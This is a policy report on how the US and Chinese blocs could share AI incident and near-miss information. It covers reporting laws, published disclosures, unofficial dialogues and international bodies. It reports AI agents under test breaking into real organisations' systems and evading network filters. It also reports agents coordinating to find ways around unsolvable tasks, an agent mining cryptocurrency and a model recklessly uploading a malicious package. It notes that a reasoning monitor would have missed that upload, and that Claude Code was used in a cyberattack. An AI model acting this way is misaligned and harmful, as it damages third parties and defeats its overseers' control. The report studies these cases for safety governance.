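# Sharing AI incident and near-miss information between rival geopolitical blocs

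## What counts as an AI incident or near miss, and who hears of it first?

AI incident sharing means telling others what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, with an AI system so that they can guard against the same fault. Companies do it with regulators, and allied governments do it with each other. Rivals rarely do it, although the need is clear. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models using similar methods, so a weakness found in an American system may well exist in a Chinese one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a standing channel for AI incidents. How much they can share through it depends partly on which incidents each government learns about.

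A bloc here is a group of states that share technology and security information with each other and limit outsiders' access to it. The American bloc includes Britain, most of the European Union, Japan and other allies, and its leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best-known developers in the Chinese bloc include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Most other countries rely on models from one or both blocs. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed places including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They judged that none of the twenty hosted a developer of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere were borderline cases, but both fell short on estimated training computation.

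### Four kinds of information

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) run its pumps, and the agent cuts off a town's supply. The company would hear first, from its alarms or customers. The firm that built the underlying model might hear days later, or never. Automated monitoring is only a partial solution. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Incidents are even harder to learn about from another country. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) describes a Ugandan system called Sunflower, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that gives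 farmers weather and planting advice in local languages. If that advice ruined a harvest, people in Uganda would know first, and neither the Chinese nor the US government would have particular reason to find out.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the same agent sends the command to close the valves, but an engineer cancels it. Often only the people on that shift know about it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries watch for near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

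Before any harm occurs, a test may produce evidence that a model acts deceptively, exceeds its permissions or has a hazardous ability. This is a dangerous-behaviour finding, and the developer or an outside evaluator normally holds it. Some evaluators are private, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models under voluntary arrangements with developers. Others belong to governments, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 the UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Each event is a finding about the model and also either a near miss or an incident, depending on what happened to the system the agent acted against.

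A misuse discovery is evidence that people are using, or could use, a model for attacks, weapons or crime. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can notice a customer asking for help with ransomware. An intelligence service may find the same operation in the traffic of hackers it already watches. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no logs to check, so the intelligence service or the victim may be the only one who knows.

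Official and scholarly definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counts only events that lead to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. EU law is similar. There is also no agreed way to count a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model, which could be one incident or hundreds. These differences could cause mistrust between governments. If one side classes the cancelled valve command as an incident and the other does not, the second will have nothing to report, and the first may suspect concealment.

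### What developers must tell their governments

A government can share only what it knows about AI incidents and near misses. It learns some of this from its own testers and spies, but it depends on companies for the rest, and they may prefer to say nothing. Warnings between states therefore depend first on domestic reporting law. The main reporting duties differ in who must report, how quickly, and whether near misses are covered.

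| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Events before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Only through a voluntary code |
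| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Some deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | As in California |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to cyberspace authorities or police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | No |

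Article 73 has the most finely graded reporting deadlines in the table, but it will presumably catch few incidents until the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems take effect. It binds providers of those systems, a legal category that covers uses such as safety components in products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so the delay does not formally affect it, but its reporting duty depends on a category whose own rules have not started. Draft guidance would narrow the duty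 further. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, providers would use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the older rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

For the models that matter most between blocs, Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the European reporting duty now in force. It applies to the model's developer and is enforceable by fines, but it sets no fixed deadline for reporting.

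California's law comes closer to covering what a foreign government would want to know. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. One of these is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or tampering with them or stealing them, where death or bodily injury results. Theft of the weights is therefore not reportable under that wording if it has not yet hurt anyone. The fourth kind, which doesn't require injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is probably where many such findings would come from. Acting against an outsider's system is not enough by itself, so the test events of July 2026 would count under this clause only if an agent had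 deceived its developer and catastrophic risk had risen as a result.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Under both American laws, developers report to a state government, but the federal government deals with Beijing, so the information has to pass through another level of government before it can reach China.

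China's shortest reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, brought into force in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant incident, by far the shortest deadline in the table. The rules cover damage from any cause to networks, data and the services that run on them, so they would not cover a model that behaves deceptively in a laboratory without causing such damage. Schwab and colleagues leave China out of their survey, but they describe the same defect elsewhere. A reporting channel designed for another field keeps its original trigger when it is used for AI, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach or outage. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI safety among the risks that authorities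 must prepare for, but it sets no deadline for AI developers.

Reporting law is weaker still outside the two leading countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have no reporting duty of their own for serious incidents, and outside the EU no developer currently has a binding duty to report one. They found no binding duty to report a near miss anywhere in the sample. Two documents come close. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines near misses, but leaves the developer to judge whether one undermines the case for the model's safety. Under South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector, firms should report as soon as they fear that an AI incident could spread through the financial system. That trigger is more demanding, but the guidelines carry no penalty.

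European-style discretion leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose from reporting. Penalties can also make people hide incidents, and India's guidelines, unlike everyone else's in the sample, propose a national incident database in which a report carries no threat of punishment. Every duty in the survey requires one company or agency to report on what it controls, and no body is responsible for combining the reports. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, a government could receive five correct reports without noticing the pattern, which is what a rival would most need to know.

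### How ready governments are to pass it on

The broadest attempt to measure this is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), from the World Internet Conference. It assesses 24 countries, including the United States and China. The conference is a Chinese-hosted body, and Premier Li Qiang addressed the opening of its annual summit in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the assessment. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself.

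The assessors checked 130 yes-or-no facts per country, such as whether an official channel for AI incident reports exists. They used these to grade each country from S (the best) down to D on 22 indicators, and counted an S or A as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for spotting and monitoring risks, around 40% for responding to incidents, and about a quarter for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. Under 30%, or at most seven countries, reached it for the indicator that covers notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases with them and holding joint exercises. Although more than half did well on taking part in international bodies and standards work, few have a routine for exchanging information between meetings.

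Even these low figures are somewhat generous as a measure of incident and near-miss sharing between rival blocs. To earn an A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and published records of incidents handled. The criteria do not cover near misses, although the indicator's name mentions them. An A on cross-border notification requires a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus either a sharing agreement with another country or a joint warning with a foreign institution. The other country can be an ally, so the United States could earn an A by working only with Britain and Australia, and the score would not show whether it had ever warned Beijing. The assessors also credit EU law separately to France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can raise three countries' scores.

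Other limits could instead lead the study to undercount sharing arrangements. The assessors used only public information, and they acknowledge that failing to find an arrangement does not prove there is none. Intelligence services do not publish their sharing agreements, so the study is likely to miss some of the most serious exchanges. It also leaves out military AI. Russia is not among the 24 countries, nor among the twenty that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, so neither study covers what Moscow would hear from its own companies. Qiao and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 August 2026, a few weeks before Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel.

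## How much does publication already carry across?

The new channel would add little if each government could learn what it needed from public sources. Much is already public. Developers post reports when their models misbehave, researchers publish the failures they find, and an official in Beijing can read both the day they appear.

Research papers cross between rival blocs most easily. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans and remained so for the rest of their data, which exclude 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author, but researchers abroad can still read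 it once it is published, and published research mostly falls outside US export controls. Publication also spreads methods. For example, a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks in 2015, and the design advanced the whole field.

However, a paper usually describes a type of failure, often months after someone found it, and seldom reports that a particular system recently did something dangerous.

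### When models under test broke into real systems

Company incident reports come closer to a warning, and an unusual number appeared in 2026. To measure a model's hacking ability, developers give it a fictional target in a sealed environment and ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see everything the model can do. In several of these tests, the model got onto the real internet and attacked real organisations.

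On 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

That notice prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, each at a different organisation. The earliest was from April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for an outside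 review, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which it published on 9 September.

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published a case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions.

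OpenAI's next disclosure came quickly. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September a training-run agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported the pause on 26 September, along with a separate disclosure that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after eleven days. OpenAI described its new controls in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

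The cases with enough published dates to work out a delay are these:

| Case (all 2026) | Happened | Developer noticed | Published | Delay from event | Missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months | Victims' names, detailed analysis |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Victims' names, all transcripts |
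| OpenAI, agents' first unintended internet access | 26 May | Late May | 26 August | 3 months | The whole episode, until the full report |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days | The warning signs in May |
| OpenAI, offline training run | 20 September | Probably the same day | By 27 September | 7 days at most | Details of the repair, until 23 October |

Anthropic's long delays arose mostly because nobody at the company knew about the cases, so no government hotline could have carried them before 24 July. The company published its first three cases six days after finding them, and a channel could shorten only that wait. Six days is little time for a company's lawyers and engineers, but some of the accidents happened much faster. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed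 by 15 real systems.

The events of July are also the best evidence that publication works. Anthropic started looking for cases two days after OpenAI's notice and found its first ones almost at once. A Chinese developer could have read the same notice and run the same search that week, and so could any other customer of Irregular. Irregular is the contractor that built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's cases, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test.

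Some of the published detail is specific enough for a rival laboratory to use. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and 93% of the test tasks they discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that could not solve a task honestly apparently kept looking for another way. The code for the test, ExploitGym, is public on GitHub, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could check whether its own models do the same.

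### Early accounts and late corrections

Anthropic's quick report in July made an important error when it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, and according to the report, Claude therefore mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

In September the company withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had taken the outputs that the model received while uploading the package and shown them, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also reran the model from key moments with stronger hints that the internet was real, and it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target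 was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It counts both as misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the model's developers intend.

A foreign developer who relied on the July version would have checked its network settings and had little reason to look at its training. The correction took 41 days. It also reported that one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. That finding matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning.

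Model documentation had given only a faint hint of this. Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its tests and known faults at length. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder forms of both behaviours, including a model that called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it in a simulated business. But the company's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe, so nobody else could have learned of it from the cards.

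OpenAI's first notice, on 21 July, was incomplete in a different way. It did not mention that the company's agents had been communicating with one another, and OpenAI named the software whose flaw they had exploited only a week later (OpenAI, 2026). One internal team had seen the messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. But the information had not spread even within OpenAI, and the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that was.

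In another case outsiders published first. On 4 September researchers said that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks (Ars Technica, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company had withheld this while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Twelve days after the researchers went public, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a voluntary disclosure procedure, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. That is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides what to report, and a finding held for a batch may be months old by the time a foreign reader sees it.

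### A warning that was also an accusation

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe how criminals and governments misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed to be the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic had detected the operation about two months earlier, in mid-September.

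Chinese developers had good reason to read the report. If Claude could do most of the work in such an attack, their own coding agents might soon do the same for anyone, including people attacking Chinese companies. But the report also accused their government of hacking, a charge Beijing routinely rejects when it comes from abroad. Beijing could hardly circulate the report to its own industry as a safety notice without seeming to accept the accusation. Nor could Beijing check the claim, since Anthropic kept its account logs and the names of the targets private.

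In principle, a notice could explain how the attackers got a commercial model to work for them without saying who they were. A Chinese agency could pass on such a notice more easily, but American companies and agencies would have found it less useful, because they also needed to know who was attacking them. A public report has to serve both audiences at once, and Anthropic wrote its report for the American one.

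### What Chinese developers and institutes publish

Fewer incident reports come out of China, but at least one striking case predates the American ones. While researchers at Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, it opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper posted at the end of 2025, about half a year before the Hugging Face break-in, describes the incident in a subsection on how the team put together safety training data. A foreign team looking for incident reports could easily have missed it there, so a developer can publicly disclose a serious event and still warn hardly anyone.

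Chinese institutes are more forthcoming about dangerous abilities in general. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory has also published tests of Chinese and American models for deception and for abilities such as hacking and self-replication. These tests are useful to American developers because they include an outside view of American models. But they cover only how models behave under test, so they don't show what has gone wrong inside Chinese companies.

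Zeng Yi's institute, Beijing-AISI, co-led the World Internet Conference assessment, which also drew on Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the model developer MiniMax, and European groups such as SaferAI. Its risk analysis partly uses statistics on publicly recorded AI incidents, so open records already inform thinking close to the government in China. Qiao and colleagues rank misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems. They also want coordinated incident reporting, so that one organisation's finding can protect others. For American readers, the document is a fair guide to what Chinese institutions worry about but a poor source on particular Chinese failures.

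Open incident databases have the same limit. The AI Incident Database draws largely on news reports, so it contains only what somebody has already made public. If a test fails at a Chinese or American company and no journalist hears about it, the database will not include it.

All the 2026 test break-ins described above involved American models. Chinese models may be less capable at hacking, or their developers may run fewer such tests or publish less about them, and an outsider cannot tell which. The lack of a report would be weak evidence that no break-in had happened, even from an honest company that shared everything it knew. Until 23 July, for example, Anthropic would truthfully have said that it knew of no such incidents.

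Open-weight models partly make up for the lack of reports. American testers can download a Chinese model and look for dangerous behaviour, whereas a Chinese institute can normally reach Claude or GPT only through the developer's servers, with the safeguards on. Open-weight models are also useful for defence. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from Beijing's Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events from the July break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It ran the model on its own hardware, so the logs of this American accident never left the company or reached China.

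### What stays private

The detailed evidence goes to a few trusted outsiders. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR, an American evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and to employees allowed to share confidential information. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, also examined OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in. The public has only one full transcript from Anthropic's four incidents. The company says releasing more could expose the organisations Claude attacked. A Chinese institute gets no more than the public does, so it must take most of Anthropic's analysis on trust.

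How much publication conveys to a rival bloc depends on the kind of information. A lesson about how agents behave when a task has no solution is still useful three months later, and developers have published such lessons in enough detail for a rival to act on them. Publication works less well for misuse discoveries, because the evidence is usually secret and the published version may name the reader's own government. Whether near misses and findings of dangerous behaviour are published depends on the developer's willingness to embarrass itself, which has varied a good deal even among American companies in a single summer. Publication is probably too slow for an incident that is still spreading, since even OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face came ten days after the intrusion began.

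A foreign government that reads a public report also has nobody to question about it. An official in Beijing who read on 26 September that OpenAI had stopped training its best models might reasonably have wanted to know whether the same gap could exist in a Chinese laboratory. OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences four weeks later.

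## What passes through unofficial dialogues and international bodies?

American and Chinese scientists, retired officers and former officials have met privately for years to discuss AI risks. Participants who have read a worrying report can at least ask about it at these meetings. Nobody speaks for a government in a Track II dialogue. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. These officials hear points first-hand and can take them back to their offices, but they are also more likely to hold back, because the other side will probably assume that a ministry approved everything they say.

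### From the meeting to the ministry

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series of unofficial talks on military AI that met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official US–China talks on AI. The American side included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before leaving and had arranged to see them again afterwards. Reporting back can also be informal. One participant, a former senior official, spoke of calling on old colleagues to "debrief over a beer" and hoped the Chinese participants did the same.

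The participants asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over. Many such meetings also follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That encourages frankness, but it would make a warning less credible. A Chinese scientist who heard about a dangerous failure at an American laboratory could repeat it in Beijing but not name the speaker or the speaker's employer, so officials there would struggle to judge whether to believe it.

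R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, argues in the Brookings think tank's podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments also value these talks because they can disown them. Edelman, who has joined Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University, says officials rarely have time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, so outsiders can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Deniability is useful for trying out a proposal but a drawback for a warning, because the government receiving the warning needs to know whether the other government stands behind it.

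### What the dialogues have produced

Brookings began its dialogue with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in October 2019, and the two had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The private Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By early 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024. This is probably the best evidence that the dialogue had influence, although the leaders could have reached so basic a principle without it.

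The teams have also spent a good deal of time on a glossary. They started with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", and set each government's published definitions side by side without trying to merge them. This work is slow, but Shanahan's experience in the other series suggests it is necessary. The two sides there had misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. The first six terms all came from military discussions, so governments that disagree about whether a near miss is an incident would still need to write down their definitions for civilian AI.

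The series that met in Thailand dealt more directly with incidents. In one exercise, a weapon hit a plane and killed a pilot from another country, and the players had to show that an algorithm, not their government, was to blame. They soon concluded that neither Washington nor Beijing would believe this explanation unless the military concerned had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency, so they began drafting standards for investigating accidents. Neither country was likely to let the other lead an inquiry into its own military, so the draft had to address how one side could trust that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The Americans hoped to finalise their proposals in Thailand. Such standards would make a later explanation more believable, but they would not establish who should contact whom on the day of the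 accident.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring in more of the people who understand the models. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Signatories of its statements include Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Some signatories might therefore hear about an incident at work long before a diplomat did.

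The first statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for governments to track AI incidents but did not call for them to share what they found with one another. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval, but proposed no procedure for alerting other countries if one did. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, recommended that each state have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities would meet in an international body, agree on incident reporting and "tripwires", and draw up a global contingency plan.

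The 2025 Shanghai statement dealt mainly with deception by AI systems. In London in April 2026, the scientists turned to attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, and made their most specific request about information sharing. The text, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments to work with industry on sharing "AI-enabled cyber threat indicators", which are signs others could use to recognise an attack. It calls arrangements among the leading AI jurisdictions essential and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility. It leaves governments to decide who would send the indicators and how quickly.

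These statements reach people in power, at least in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. In Venice, they presented their statement to a group of policymakers and others that included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The account describes no equivalent session with senior American officials.

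In April 2026, a smaller American group made a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to oversee and correct advanced AI reliably. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts the trip. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, presented the "indications and warning" approach of his think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Intelligence services use this approach to decide in advance which signs would precede a crisis, and then watch for them. The visitors spoke at two forums and talked privately with researchers, officials and industry representatives. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but announced no common list of signs and no arrangement for reporting them. A common list could be valuable because a government could then report which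 sign had appeared in a short message, without describing the model involved.

### The objections, and what participants answer

Critics suspect that China uses such meetings to gather intelligence. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that someone at every meeting has that job and doesn't mind, because "we actually want to impart information" and an intelligence report may get it to the top faster. That argument is good for general ideas about safety but much less persuasive for an unfixed fault, where details meant for defenders could help an attacker. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also warn that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable their own country's systems are.

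Slowness is a more serious objection for incident sharing. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held fourteen rounds in under seven years, about one every six months, and IDAIS has met less often. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China Center and has taken part throughout, replies that progress is "very jagged", with sudden gains after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Governments signed that treaty in 1963, six years after the first conference. That pace is reasonable for a treaty but too slow for an incident like Claude's malicious package, which was on a public library for only about an hour.

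According to an article on China-US Focus, another problem is that most participants in Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and few from industry. IDAIS is a partial exception, but the political climate makes it harder to bring in more engineers. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Xiao calls for safe venues online or in third countries, and argues that researchers should not have to worry that a good-faith technical discussion will make their next trip abroad more difficult.

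### Where the international bodies fit

The main international bodies on AI are more permanent than a private dialogue, but none has a public procedure for receiving an incident report from one government and passing it to another. Most of them work from published evidence or hold general discussions.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is the closest thing to a common reference. Governments asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts controlled the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China backed this edition but the United States declined to, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a critical commentary by Equitable Futures. The report is still useful to both sides,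 and Xiao proposes organising the official US–China dialogue around its three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. However, the report synthesises existing evidence, so it will not normally include an incident that a company keeps secret.

The UN's scientific panel does similar work with a wider membership. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel easier for rival governments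 to accept, but also an unlikely place to send an urgent warning. Its planned briefs cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

Governments discuss such findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned, which could include lessons from incidents that are already over. All 193 member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days after that session closed, and the next one is not until May 2027, in New York. The dialogue currently has no mandate to meet again after that. In written submissions before the Geneva session, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups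 ranked safety first.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, could in time become a channel for incident information, but not between China and the United States, which has not joined. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counts 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, and Fudan University (2026) reports that Iran, Vietnam and others signed on 31 July. The ministry describes the organisation's aims only in general terms, as cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's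 main functions as harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither description includes incident reporting. If members added it, a country such as Indonesia or Brazil that uses models from both blocs might learn of Chinese failures sooner and could pass the information on.

On the American side, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. Members compare test methods and run joint tests, so they are well placed to recognise a finding of dangerous behaviour and tell one another. A Chinese institute would have to wait for the finding to be published. Singapore might be able to help, since it belongs to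 the network and a scientist from its AI safety institute signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, but this is a personal link without a formal procedure behind it. The G7, a group of rich democracies, also discussed incident sharing at its June 2026 summit, again without China.

Visitors to a UN conference in Geneva that summer told Edelman that AI needed its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman doubts that an international organisation could keep up with the technology. Intergovernmental bodies also usually exclude companies, which is a problem because states do not have the monopoly on AI that they have on nuclear weapons, and private developers discovered most of the incidents of 2026. Xiao calls the same problem within each country an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about frontier risks while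 governments have the power to act.

### Has a live warning crossed this way?

There appears to be no public record of anyone in one bloc reporting a live AI incident to the other through any of these dialogues or bodies. For the private dialogues, this is weak evidence that no warnings were passed, because discreet participants would not announce them, and a scientist may well have privately warned a friend in the other bloc. Chatham House, a London institute, says established personal contacts could help in an AI crisis.

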